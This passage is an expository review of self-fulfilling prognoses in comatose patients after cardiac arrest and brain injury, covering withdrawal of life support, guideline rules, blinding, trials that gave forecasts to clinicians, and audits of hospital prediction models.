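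The study's long follow-up is its more useful contribution. About 25% of patients went from full dependence to partial independence between six months and two years after the injury, and 13% did so in the second year. A study that ended at six months would have missed these recoveries. Eagle says in UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) that patients who recover well often do not follow commands until almost two weeks after the injury. But the researchers acknowledge that most survivors do not regain even partial independence, and that some families may be unable to support a patient for two years.

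Results from this hospital may not apply everywhere. John Kanter, a neurosurgeon there, told UPMC that survival can depend on which doctor is on call, and that his hospital has historically waited longer than others before making irreversible decisions. If so, its patients may have had more time to recover, and those from whom doctors withdrew treatment may have had clearer signs of a poor outcome.

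### Finding matches in Korea and Italy

Within one hospital, the patients whose treatment continues tend to be those who look more likely to recover. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) partly avoided this problem by taking comparison patients from the Korean and Italian cohorts described in the previous section, where doctors rarely or never withdrew treatment. They matched these patients with 497 patients from two international cardiac arrest trials whose doctors had withdrawn treatment more than 72 hours after the arrest. The two patients in each pair had the same number of the European guideline's poor prognostic signs.

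Of the 497 patients, 303 had two or more of these signs, the minimum the guideline requires. None of their matches had a good outcome after six months, nor did any of the 413 Korean and Italian patients with two or more signs. Finding no recoveries among 413 patients is still consistent with a true recovery rate of up to about 1%. Many of these patients also appear in the earlier Korean and Italian studies, so this result does not independently confirm those findings.

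When Lagebrant and colleagues matched patients regardless of how many poor signs they had, 55 of 298 Korean comparison patients (18%) and 43 of 166 Italian ones (26%) had a good outcome. About half of the matched patients had two or more poor signs, and none of them had a good outcome. Among patients with an uncertain prognosis, meaning fewer than two poor signs, the rates were 55 of 148 (37%) in Korea and 43 of 94 (46%) in Italy. The abstract mistakenly gives 18% and 26% as the rates for this group.

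These rates probably overestimate how often patients would have had good outcomes if treatment had not been withdrawn. The full Korean comparison group had 339 good outcomes among 975 patients. Youn and colleagues' study of patients in the same registry who were still unconscious on day four without sedatives included only 108 good outcomes, so most of the 339 had probably woken by then or were still under sedation. Matching on poor signs does not remove these patients, because a patient who wakes on day two can be matched with a comatose patient whose tests are inconclusive, since neither has poor signs.

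Stopping treatment later was not necessarily safer. Among the matches of patients whose treatment stopped after the median time of 143 hours, 23–30% recovered, compared with 10–15% among the matches of those whose treatment stopped sooner. This is probably because doctors decided quickly when the signs were clear. Only 54% of the later group had two or more poor signs, compared with 71% of the earlier group.

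Lagebrant and colleagues also compared all eligible patients in the trials with similar patients in Korea and Italy, whether or not doctors had withdrawn treatment. Because this compares whole policies, the result does not depend on which patients doctors chose for withdrawal. About 31–32% of patients had a good outcome under either policy, but 4% survived with a poor outcome where doctors could withdraw treatment, compared with 10–12% where they rarely or never did. By this measure, withdrawal mainly reduced the number of severely disabled survivors.

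Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 85 to 88 of the 497 patients would have had a good outcome with continued treatment. That is about 3% of the 2,768 eligible patients in the trials, a small enough loss that better care in the trial hospitals could have hidden it in the comparison.

### How many of these deaths were avoidable?

The matched studies also show how many comparison patients died or survived with worse outcomes. The figures below are rounded and given per 100 comparison patients. They use each study's own definition of a good outcome, which for brain injury is partial independence.

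| Patients whose treatment stopped | Source of comparison patients | Good outcome | Alive with a worse outcome | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest, within three days | North American trial | 16 | 8 | 75 |
| Cardiac arrest, after three days | Korea | 18 | 14 | 68 |
| Cardiac arrest, after three days | Italy | 26 | 22 | 52 |
| As above, with two or more poor signs | Korea | 0 | 15 | 85 |
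| As above, with two or more poor signs | Italy | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| Severe brain injury | TRACK-TBI | At least 14 | At most 30 | 55 |

In the first three rows and the last, between a quarter and a half of the comparison patients survived, and many of them recovered well. This supports the view that withdrawal causes many avoidable deaths. However, most patients in every row still died, and those who recovered well may have had better prospects from the start. The expert estimates also count against that view, since even the generous calculation implied recovery in only 11% of cases.

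The evidence is clearest for cardiac arrest patients with two or more of the guideline's signs of a poor outcome. If treatment had continued, some of them would have survived with severe disability, but few if any would have recovered well. For this group, there is little support for the claim that stopping treatment caused many avoidable deaths, unless survival with severe disability counts as a good outcome, as it would for some patients and families.

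Some patients whose doctors withdrew treatment in the first three days, or without two signs of a poor prognosis, would almost certainly have recovered well. The number is very uncertain. If 16% of the estimated 9,200 early withdrawals a year in the United States prevented a good recovery, nearly 1,500 people a year were affected. If the share is 2%, which is closer to what the experts' estimates imply, the number is about 180. These studies do not rule out either figure.

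The uncertainty also affects research on new treatments, because researchers must decide how to count deaths that follow the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. Healy, Edlow and Bodien simulated brain injury studies in *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, using six sets of assumptions about why doctors withdraw treatment and how the patients would have done if it had continued. If some of these patients might have had a good outcome, the choice of analysis can change a study's results. Elmer and colleagues suggest building expert estimates into prognostic models, perhaps as a range from the most pessimistic estimate to the most optimistic. They advise against simply averaging the estimates, because experts who disagree may have fundamentally different views of how patients recover.

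## Changes of protocol: later decisions, deferred orders and an indeterminate category

Most of the avoidable deaths after cardiac arrest, however many there are, probably occur among patients whose doctors withdrew treatment within three days or without two signs of a poor prognosis. Current guidelines advise against both practices. These rules restrict when and how doctors may act on test results, but do not make any single test more accurate.

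### Waiting at least 72 hours

*European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* (Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues, 2025) advises doctors not to judge a comatose patient's neurological prognosis until at least 72 hours after cardiac arrest. The American Heart Association starts the waiting period later, once the patient is back at normal temperature and off sedatives. For patients who were cooled, that usually means waiting at least five days after the arrest. The Association accepts earlier decisions in some cases, for example when the patient's own wishes are clear or the brain has herniated catastrophically.

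One reason to wait is that sedatives can make a patient look more badly injured than they are. A common rule is to wait five half-lives before examining a patient. Even for propofol, a short-acting sedative with a half-life of 2.3 to 4.7 hours, that can take almost 24 hours. The wait is longer if the kidneys or liver are failing.

Waiting also gives patients time to wake up. Those who wake after a cardiac arrest typically do so within three or four days, and a patient who is awake and obeying commands is no longer at risk from a mistaken forecast about coma.

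Nolan and colleagues cite three studies in which 22%, 29% and 34% of the patients who woke did so at least 48 hours after sedation stopped. Between 73% and 90% of these late awakeners had a good outcome. The last patients to wake did so 11, 12 and 23 days after sedation stopped. Early withdrawal of life support may have hidden other patients who would have woken late. These percentages do not measure a comatose patient's chance of recovery, which falls with each day in a coma.

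Sedation seems to cause many of the late awakenings. In a before-and-after study of 460 patients, those who received propofol and remifentanil had about 92% lower odds of waking late than those who received the longer-acting combination of midazolam and fentanyl. Using shorter-acting drugs may therefore prevent some mistakes without a longer wait.

A 72-hour minimum is still too short for some patients, including at least a quarter of those who recovered well in Pittsburgh. The evidence that waiting saves lives comes mainly from matched studies, which probably overestimate the benefit. The American Heart Association strongly recommends delaying the prognosis until drug effects have passed, but it recommends the 72-hour minimum less strongly. It bases both recommendations on non-randomised studies.

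### Why doctors still decide early

Many hospitals do not follow the rule. Nolan and colleagues cite a study of nine American hospitals in which the rate of withdrawal for neurological reasons within 72 hours ranged from 20% to 60%. Rates were lower at hospitals that consulted neurologists more often. A nationwide British study found similar variation.

Part of the explanation is what some doctors call the "window of opportunity for death". The brain stem, which controls breathing, withstands a lack of oxygen better than the parts that support awareness. A patient may therefore start to breathe unaided without regaining consciousness. Stopping the ventilator would then no longer cause death, and the patient might live for years in a vegetative state. Families and doctors who want to avoid this can feel they must decide quickly.

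The fear has some basis. In an Italian study, 61 of 195 survivors (31%) were in a vegetative state six months after the arrest, compared with 1 of 243 in a northern European study. Withdrawal was much more common in northern Europe, which is probably the main reason for the difference.

Other causes of early decisions may be easier to fix. Nolan and colleagues mention poor communication between families and medical teams, and discomfort with uncertainty. Access to tests may matter too. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, a before-and-after study, links better compliance with guidelines to processing a blood test locally.

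### The European algorithm, step by step

The European guideline combines the waiting period with a rule for counting signs. Resuscitation Council UK has adopted the same two-sign rule. In the 2025 version, doctors proceed as follows:

1. They wait until at least 72 hours after the arrest and rule out other explanations for the coma, such as sedatives, muscle relaxants, low body temperature or sepsis. The remaining steps apply only to patients who are still not awake and obeying commands.
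2. They count how many of six unfavourable signs the patient has:
   - no pupil reflexes and no corneal reflexes at 72 hours or later
   - no cortical response to nerve stimulation on either side, at 24 hours or later
   - a "highly malignant" EEG after 24 hours, meaning that brain activity is almost absent or appears only in bursts between long flat periods
   - a neuron-specific enolase (NSE) level above 60 micrograms per litre at 48 or 72 hours
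   - continuous, generalised muscle jerks lasting at least 30 minutes, within the first 72 hours
   - widespread brain damage on a CT or MRI scan.
3. If the patient has two or more of these signs, a poor outcome is very likely.
4. Otherwise, they look for favourable signs: a purposeful movement in response to pain, a normal NSE level, a continuous EEG without abnormal discharges, or an MRI scan without the changes that indicate damage from lack of oxygen. These suggest that the patient may recover.
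5. If the patient has neither two unfavourable signs nor any favourable one, the outcome is **indeterminate**. Doctors keep observing the patient and repeat the assessment later.

The result is a forecast, and Nolan and colleagues ask doctors to discuss withdrawal of treatment separately, because that decision also depends on the patient's age, other illnesses and preferences.

The American Heart Association also tells doctors not to rely on a single finding, but it does not set a minimum number of signs. It is stricter about some tests. In its summary diagram (American Heart Association, 2025), an EEG with bursts between flat periods counts only if it is recorded at least 72 hours after the arrest and without sedation, whereas the European rule accepts it after 24 hours.

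### How well the two-sign rule works

Three multicentre studies with 1,791 patients tested the 2021 version of the algorithm. All three found a false positive rate of 0%, with confidence intervals that reached at most 3.7%.

Nolan and colleagues give an interval of 0–1.2% for a multicentre study mostly in central and northern Europe, and 0–3.4% for the multicentre Korean study by Youn and colleagues. Withdrawal of treatment could have hidden errors in the European study. Doctors in the Korean study rarely withdrew treatment, so its result is more convincing despite the wider interval.

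Even the Korean result falls short of the standard that many medical staff want. In a survey of 640 healthcare providers, 51% said that a test used to justify withdrawal should wrongly mark no more than 0.1% of patients who might recover. Researchers would need to observe about 3,700 recoveries without error to bring the upper limit of the interval down to 0.1%, and the Korean study had 108 recoveries.

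Requiring two signs works best when their errors are unrelated. If each sign wrongly indicates a poor outcome in 7% of the patients who recover, and the errors are independent, both signs will be wrong in only about 0.5% of them. But leftover sedation can suppress both a patient's reflexes and EEG, and one patient in Goetze and colleagues' German study recovered after showing both signs.

The rule also depends on who reads the tests. In a study of 845 patients from TTM2, a trial of temperature control after cardiac arrest, hospitals assessed the EEGs themselves. Highly malignant patterns had a false positive rate of 7%. Nolan and colleagues suggest that some hospitals may have applied the criteria poorly.

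### The patients without a clear forecast

The 2021 algorithm left almost half of patients with an indeterminate outcome, and 21% of those patients recovered. Out of every 100 patients, roughly 50 would be indeterminate and about 10 of those would recover. If doctors treated indeterminate patients as hopeless, they would cause many avoidable deaths without breaking the two-sign rule.

The 2025 version adds favourable signs partly to shrink this group. The review *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* estimates that unfavourable signs identify 50–60% of patients as very likely to have a poor outcome, and that favourable signs could reduce the uncertain share to 20–30%. In one large study of patients with fewer than two unfavourable signs, more than 60% of those with at least one favourable sign had a good outcome, and more than 80% of those with two did.

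Favourable signs can also indicate that an unfavourable one may be misleading. In another analysis, 33 of 104 patients (32%) with one unfavourable sign and at least one favourable sign had a good outcome six months later. A second study found that 11% of patients with one sign of each kind recovered, compared with 3% of those with an unfavourable sign alone. The two studies differ on how much a favourable sign improves the prognosis, but both support waiting when the signs conflict.

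There is some evidence that doctors act differently when a forecast is openly uncertain. Rohaut and colleagues classed the prognoses of patients at their French hospital as good, uncertain or poor. Most patients had been injured about a month earlier, and cardiac arrest was one of several causes.

| Prognosis | Share of patients | Treatment later withdrawn | At least partly independent after a year |
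|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 22% | 4.5% | 33% |
| Uncertain | 45.5% | 15.5% | 20% |
| Poor | 32.5% | 60.8% | 0% |

A hospital that had to call every patient either "good" or "poor" would have put some of the patients with an uncertain prognosis in the group where withdrawal was four times as common. The table cannot show how many extra withdrawals would have followed, because these patients also had better test results than those with a poor prognosis. More testing reduced the share of patients with an uncertain prognosis from 57.5% when the team used fewer than six kinds of test to 32.1% when it used six or more.

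An indeterminate result protects patients only if doctors respond by continuing treatment. Lagebrant and colleagues found that 194 of the 497 trial patients whose doctors withdrew treatment after 72 hours had fewer than two of the guideline's signs. Doctors may have had other reasons for some of these decisions, such as failing organs or the patient's wishes, but there were too many to assume that doctors reliably give patients more time when the prognosis is uncertain.

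### Deferring do-not-resuscitate orders after brain haemorrhage

After a brain haemorrhage, doctors can restrict treatment early by writing a do-not-resuscitate order. American stroke guidelines advise doctors to give full treatment at first and postpone new orders, unless the patient had already asked for limits on treatment.

In 2015, Morgenstern and colleagues reported on patients who received full medical support, with no new do-not-resuscitate orders in the first days after a haemorrhage. Fewer of them died than the ICH score predicted. We would expect this if early orders contribute to deaths, because the score's predictions include deaths after treatment was withdrawn.

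However, the study had no control group. It compared outcomes with those predicted by a score built from patients treated years earlier, and care for brain haemorrhage may have improved since then. Patients whose families and doctors agree to full treatment may also have better prospects than others with the same score.

In the original cohort, 72% of patients with a score of 3 died within 30 days. Suppose a hospital defers orders for 100 such patients and 50 die. Compared with the original cohort, deferral appears to have prevented 22 deaths. But if 55 would have died under the hospital's usual practice, deferral prevented only 5. Without a control group, we cannot tell which is true.

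A proper comparison would also need to follow both groups for months and record disability as well as survival.

### What blinding protects

Blinding means keeping information from someone whose judgement it might influence. It is a common response to self-fulfilling prognoses, but its effect depends on who is blinded.

| Who does not know | What they do not know | What this protects | What can still go wrong |
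|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor giving the prognosis | Which trial treatment the patient received | The comparison between treatments | The prognosis can still be wrong and lead to withdrawal |
| The treating team | The result of a test under study | The estimate of that test's error rate | The team may withdraw treatment because of other tests |
| The specialist reading an EEG or scan | The patient's condition and outcome | The reading of the test | The reading may still influence treatment |
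| The person recording the outcome | The test result or trial treatment | The classification of survivors | Deaths after withdrawal have already occurred |

STEPCARE, a group of three trials in patients unconscious after cardiac arrest, uses the first kind. Each patient enters all three trials, and the researchers plan to enrol 3,500 people. *Continuous deep sedation versus minimal sedation after cardiac arrest and resuscitation (SED‐CARE)* (Ceric, Dankiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial comparing 36 hours of deep sedation with minimal sedation. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (Holgersson, Niemelä and colleagues, 2025) describes the second trial, and *Higher versus lower mean arterial blood pressure after cardiac arrest and resuscitation* (Niemelä, Reinikainen and colleagues, 2025) describes the third.

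In all three trials, a physician who does not know the patient's treatment group gives a prognosis 72 hours after the patient enters the trial, but makes no recommendation about withdrawing treatment. Before then, doctors may not withdraw treatment on the basis of an expected poor neurological outcome.

Without these precautions, a doctor who believed in one of the treatments might make more optimistic forecasts for the patients who received it. Those patients would stay on life support longer, more of them might survive, and the treatment would seem to work even if it did nothing. Earlier trials of temperature control faced the same risk. In the two TTM trials, which enrolled 950 and 1,900 patients, lower temperatures brought no benefit.

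The protection is incomplete because the treating team knows which treatment each patient received and still decides whether to withdraw life support. In the sedation trial, any patients in the deep-sedation group who still have drugs in their blood at 72 hours may also look worse, even to an assessor who does not know their group. The 36 hours between the end of the planned sedation and the assessment should be enough for most patients to clear propofol, but may not be for those with kidney or liver failure.

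Holgersson and colleagues expected the last six-month follow-up in 2026 or 2027. The trials test approaches to sedation, fever and blood pressure, but they cannot show whether blinding or the 72-hour wait saves lives, because these rules apply to every patient.

Hiding a test result from the treating team keeps the test from fulfilling its own predictions and protects patients in the study if a new test turns out to be wrong. Nolan and colleagues point out that this is often impractical or unethical. Doctors can hardly avoid noticing a patient's reflexes, and concealing an EEG or a brain scan could leave a seizure or dangerous swelling untreated.

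Blood markers are easier to hide, and researchers have evaluated some of them this way. In a large study from the first TTM trial, an NSE threshold of 48 micrograms per litre at 48 hours had a false positive rate of 2% (1–5%). The 2006 guideline reported 0% for a threshold of only 33. Blinding probably explains only part of the difference, since laboratory methods also vary, but the newer estimate is more trustworthy.

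### Ranking the remedies

No randomised comparison has provided strong evidence that any of these remedies improves patients' outcomes. They rank roughly as follows, from the strongest case for saving lives to the weakest.

| Remedy | Effect on outcomes | Effect on measurement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at least 72 hours | Probably prevents some deaths; number very uncertain | Reveals patients who wake in the meantime | Extra days of intensive care |
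| Two signs and an indeterminate category | Probably prevents some deaths; not measured directly | Far fewer false predictions of a poor outcome than with weak single signs | More tests, and sometimes weeks of uncertainty |
| Deferring do-not-resuscitate orders | Unproven; fewer deaths than a score predicted | Little, without a control group | Possible survival with severe disability |
| Blinding | No direct evidence of benefit | Fairer trials and more accurate error rates | Doctors may lack useful information |

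Waiting comes first because early withdrawal of treatment is still common and the mechanism is clear. It requires a moderate amount of extra care if few patients need a long stay. If doctors who would have withdrawn treatment from 100 patients after one day waited until day three, they would add at most 200 days of intensive care before the decision. Estimates from matched studies and expert reviews suggest that between 2 and 16 of these patients would recover well, or one good recovery for about every 12 to 100 extra days. The calculation leaves out the later care of survivors, including those with severe disabilities.

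The indeterminate category can cost more per patient, because some late awakeners need weeks of treatment and most patients who remain indeterminate still do badly. It is also harder on families, who have to wait in uncertainty while the patient may pass the point at which stopping the ventilator would allow death. Nolan and colleagues advise doctors to tell families early when the situation is grave, so that they have time to adjust before any decision. That may ease the distress of waiting, but it also means that families hear a forecast before the evidence is complete.

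## Randomised trials of giving forecasts to clinicians

Randomised trials have tested what happens when some doctors receive a forecast and others do not. Because chance decides who sees it, the two groups of patients are alike on average. Differences in what the doctors do therefore measure the forecast's influence, and differences in how the patients fare measure its benefit or harm. Researchers do not have to match patients using incomplete records or rely on the accuracy of a model in use, which can rise while patients do worse.

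### Why researchers randomise clinics and wards

The simplest design randomises individual patients. But a doctor who sees forecasts for half of her patients may start to think differently about the other half, so the control group receives part of the intervention. Researchers therefore often run a cluster trial, which randomises clinicians, wards or hospitals.

Randomising doctors rather than patients reduces statistical power, because patients of the same doctor tend to receive similar care. If each doctor has 100 patients and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.02, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about 3. A trial of 3,000 patients then has about as much power as one that randomises 1,000 patients individually.

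In a stepped-wedge trial, all clusters start with usual care and switch to the intervention one after another, in random order. Researchers can then compare each cluster with its own past. However, the intervention periods come later on average, so researchers have to separate the intervention's effect from other changes over time, which is hard with few clusters. An Australian trial of risk-of-death notices, described in *Process evaluation of a tailored nudge intervention to promote appropriate care*, had only three hospitals to randomise.

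### Forecasts that changed little

*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reported the results of SUPPORT, the best-known trial. The researchers randomised physicians by specialty group at five American teaching hospitals, with 2,652 patients in the intervention group and 2,152 in the control group. All the patients had life-threatening illnesses, and nearly half of those in the wider study died within six months.

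Physicians in the intervention group received each patient's estimated chance of survival for every day up to six months, along with forecasts of disability and resuscitation outcomes. A specially trained nurse also talked repeatedly with patients, families and staff about the prognosis and the patient's wishes. The table compares the two groups on the five outcomes the trial aimed to change. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

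| Outcome | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Writing or timing of do-not-resuscitate orders | 1.02 (0.90–1.15) |
| Physicians' knowledge that a patient did not want resuscitation | 1.22 (0.99–1.49) |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 (0.87–1.07) |
| Reported pain | 1.15 (1.00–1.33) |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 (0.99–1.12) |

None of the five clearly improved. Even conversations hardly changed, with 40% of intervention patients discussing their preferences about resuscitation, against 37% of controls.

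Poor delivery does not seem to explain this. Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000), in *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, found that 83% of the prognostic reports reached the medical team on time on day three. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, examined ten explanations, including that doctors could too easily ignore the nurses and that the intervention was "too polite", and judged each inadequate. Lynn had herself helped to run SUPPORT.

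A simpler explanation is that physicians learned little from the forecasts. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.78 and ranked patients no better than the physicians' own estimates did. Combining the two raised the AUC only to 0.82. SUPPORT is therefore good evidence that an accurate forecast does not always change decisions, but weaker evidence about forecasts that are much better than the reader's own.

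A later trial, REVEAL-HF, tested the forecast almost alone, without a nurse. At four Yale-affiliated hospitals, some doctors treating patients with heart failure saw an alert in the electronic record that gave the patient's risk of dying within a year. The main outcome, which DocWire News' *No Risk Reduction With Medical Record Revelation* describes as a combination of death and rehospitalisation, occurred in 38.9% of the alert group and 39.3% of the control group. 2 Minute Medicine's *Provision of 1-year mortality data for patients hospitalized with heart failure* reports one-year mortality of 27.1% with the alert and 26.1% without, and no difference in prescriptions or palliative care referrals. AJMC adds that referrals rose with predicted risk equally in both groups, which suggests that doctors were already recognising the sicker patients without the alert.

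### A list of names and a text message

Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) got a much larger response in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*. They wanted oncologists to hold more "serious illness conversations", structured talks about a patient's understanding of the illness and goals for treatment. Their stepped-wedge trial combined nine Pennsylvania clinics into eight groups. After four weeks of usual care, two groups switched to the mortality estimates and nudges every four weeks.

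An algorithm estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. The intervention then worked as follows:

1. Every Thursday, clinicians received an email comparing their number of recent conversations with their colleagues'.
2. The email linked to a list of up to six of the following week's patients with the highest predicted risk, leaving out anyone below 10%. It described them as patients who might benefit from a conversation.
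3. On the morning of the appointment, the clinician got a text message about the patient, unless the clinician had opted out or a conversation had taken place in the past two months.

In the first 16 weeks, serious illness conversations occurred at 3.6% of visits by high-risk patients under usual care and 15.2% under the intervention. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics for 40 weeks and found a lasting increase, from 3.4% to 13.5%. Conversations also rose from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits by patients the algorithm had not flagged. In a trial randomised by patient, this kind of spillover would have reduced the measured difference between groups.

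The trial cannot separate the effect of the forecast from that of the emails and texts. Clinicians had already been getting weekly comparisons with their peers for about a year, including during the control period, which suggests that the list and the texts caused most of the change. But nobody received texts about unflagged patients, so the emails or a change of habit must have contributed too. A later trial at the same cancer centre, summarised in *Proceedings of the 16th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2024), gave the high-risk list even to its control group, so it could measure what peer comparisons add to a forecast but not what the forecast does alone.

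Effects on treatment were smaller. Among patients who died, the share who had received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Most of this fall occurred among unflagged patients. The raw figures imply that the odds fell by about 30%, but Manz and colleagues' adjusted estimate is 75%, so much of the apparent effect depends on how they adjusted for clinic and period. Intensive care use, hospice enrolment and deaths in hospital did not change detectably.

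### Asking doctors for their own forecast

The PONDER-ICU trial tested two prompts in the electronic record at 17 intensive care units in ten North Carolina hospitals. *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on 3,500 hospital stays by patients with a chronic serious illness who had spent at least 48 hours on a ventilator. One prompt asked doctors to forecast the patient's survival and ability to function in six months. The other asked whether they had offered care focused on comfort and, if not, why not. Hospitals moved in random order from usual care to one prompt and then to both.

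Neither prompt changed the length of stay, which was the main outcome, or the rate of death in hospital, which was 35.7% of admissions. The researchers counted each death as a very long stay so that a prompt that hastened deaths would not appear to shorten stays. Counting deaths as short stays gave similar results.

The prognosis prompt had no detectable effect on any other outcome either. Of patients whose clinicians saw the comfort-care prompt, 10.9% went to hospice, compared with 8.9% with both prompts and 7.3% under usual care. Orders for comfort care came after 3.6 days with the comfort-care prompt, compared with 4.5 days under usual care. These results may be due to chance. Courtright and colleagues had 22 secondary outcomes and three intervention groups, which allows up to 66 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about three positive results even if the prompts did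 nothing, and they found three. In *Nudges for Prognosis and Comfort Care in the ICU*, a discussion hosted by Smith, Courtright replies that more hospice use and earlier comfort-care orders follow naturally from a prompt to offer comfort care. That is fair, though a second trial would be more convincing.

### Hypothetical patients, and families

In an earlier experiment with a hypothetical patient, prompting doctors to focus on prognosis made them more willing to offer comfort care. When the same research group tested the idea on 116 intensive care doctors in a realistic simulation, the effect disappeared. Experiments on paper may therefore overstate how much a forecast changes real decisions.

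Clinicians can respond very differently to the same forecast. Relias Media's *Hippocrates in the ICU* describes a study in which clinicians read case descriptions that included a predicted chance of survival from a standard severity score. For the same patient, some chose full treatment and others chose comfort care only.

Language models have had less testing of this kind. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* includes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through standardised cases with or without a language model. The median reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The task was diagnosis, so the trial did not measure how far a language model's prognosis would shift a decision about life support.

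Better information may not be enough for families either. One trial gave a personalised web-based decision aid to the relatives of about 280 patients who had spent at least ten days on a ventilator. Pallimed's *Decision-Making in the ICU* (2019), a palliative care blog commentary, concluded from the trial that a lack of good information is not the main problem with these decisions.

Defaults, by contrast, can change people's choices without any forecast. Smith's guests recall two randomised trials of advance directives, the forms on which people record their wishes for future care. When comfort care was already selected on the form, around 80% kept that choice. Far fewer chose comfort care when life-extending treatment was preselected, and hardly anyone switched after learning about the experiment.

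### What made a forecast influential

| Trial | What doctors received | Action requested | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | Survival estimates and a nurse's help | No single action | None detected |
| REVEAL-HF | One-year risk of death | None | None detected |
| Pennsylvania oncology clinics | List of high-risk patients | Hold a conversation | About four times as many conversations |
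| PONDER-ICU, prognosis prompt | Request for their own forecast | Record it | None detected |
| PONDER-ICU, comfort-care prompt | No forecast | Offer comfort care or explain why not | Possibly more hospice use and earlier comfort care |

The oncology trial converted predicted probabilities into a short list of patients, tied the list to one action and by default sent doctors a reminder on the day they could act. Its results differ from SUPPORT's less than they appear to, because the two trials measured different things. The oncology trial measured documented conversations, which its text messages directly prompted. SUPPORT mostly measured later consequences, and on such outcomes the oncology trial also found little effect apart from the change in chemotherapy.

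The 10% threshold suits a conversation, which does little harm if the patient lives for years. Only about a third of the flagged patients died during the study, so if doctors had used the same list to decide whose treatment to stop, they could have wrongly stopped treatment for most of the patients on it. A prompt or default makes doctors more likely to act on a forecast, including when it is wrong.

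A forecast's influence can also save lives. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* describes a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. Software read each patient's electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and warned the doctor if the risk of death was high.

The trial, published in 2024, randomised individual patients under the care of 39 physicians. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group had died, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The forecast was self-defeating in a beneficial way. It may have succeeded because it gave doctors information they could not easily get from the electrocardiogram themselves.

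Another trial of electrocardiogram software found no such effect. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, doctors who saw the predictions ordered heart ultrasounds for 17.1% of patients, compared with 17.3% in the control group. Mortality was also about the same in both groups.

### Could these trials have detected a self-fulfilling harm?

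The trials mostly could not detect self-fulfilling forecasts. The oncology trial did not compare survival between the groups, and it measured treatment near death only among patients who died. Suppose a patient stopped chemotherapy that would have given her another two years, and died a month later. She would be recorded as having had no chemotherapy in her last 14 days, an outcome the researchers considered good.

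PONDER-ICU did compare deaths, which matters because such prompts could clearly do harm if a patient who would have recovered receives comfort care instead. Scott Halpern, one of the trial's researchers, told Smith that it would take real creativity to think of how the prompts might harm anyone, and pointed out that mortality had not differed. But with fewer than 900 stays per group on average, the trial could easily have missed a rise in hospital mortality of three or four percentage points. Hospital mortality also excludes patients who die after moving to a hospice. The trial's other mortality measures showed no difference either, which is some reassurance, but they are limited by the same sample size.

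Suppose a forecast leads doctors to stop treating 5% of patients, and a tenth of those would otherwise have survived. If 47% of patients would die without the forecast, mortality rises to 47.5%. An individually randomised trial would need more than 300,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, far more than the 4,804 in SUPPORT.

Researchers can do much better by running the model silently in the control group and comparing only the patients it flags. If the model flags 10% of patients as very likely to die, and all the extra deaths occur among them, their mortality might rise from 80% to 85%. The trial would then need about 1,800 flagged patients, or 18,000 in total. Flagged patients in the control group would also give a fairer estimate of how often the forecast is wrong, as in blinded tests.

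The Taiwanese trial came closest to this. Among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, the alert reduced the hazard of death by 31% (confidence interval 10% to 47%), so an increase of similar size would probably have been visible too. Manz and colleagues also ran their algorithm silently during the control periods, but every clinic had switched to the intervention within 16 weeks, which left little time to compare survival.

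Trials like the Taiwanese one are rare. In April 2024, Topol noted in *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving* that none of the 88 published randomised trials of medical AI reviewed a week earlier had reducing mortality as its main goal. Research on prompts has a similar gap. The systematic review *Enhancing goals of care discussions* uses documentation of a conversation as its primary outcome, which cannot show whether anyone died sooner. None of the trials described here randomised doctors' access to a prognosis for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, where a pessimistic forecast most directly leads to death.

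## Audits of machine-learned predictors in hospital use

Hospitals often adopt prediction models without a randomised trial. Most of the evidence about these models comes from audits, in which researchers examine the patterns a model has learned or compare its forecasts with what happened. Researchers studying pneumonia, sepsis and coma have found versions of the same problem. Hospital records contain the effects of doctors' decisions, and a model trained on them can reproduce those effects as if they were the course of the disease.

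### Pneumonia: why asthma looked protective

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), they built eight kinds of model from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. About 11% of the patients died in hospital. Among the 30% of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

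Every patient in the data had been admitted to hospital, so to apply the results to home treatment, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this openly. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues made the same assumption in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), which tested a system that learned if-then rules. The project's doctors wanted mortality of no more than about 1% among patients labelled low risk. One set of rules achieved this, with 15 deaths among 1,521 low-risk patients, but all 1,521 had received hospital care.

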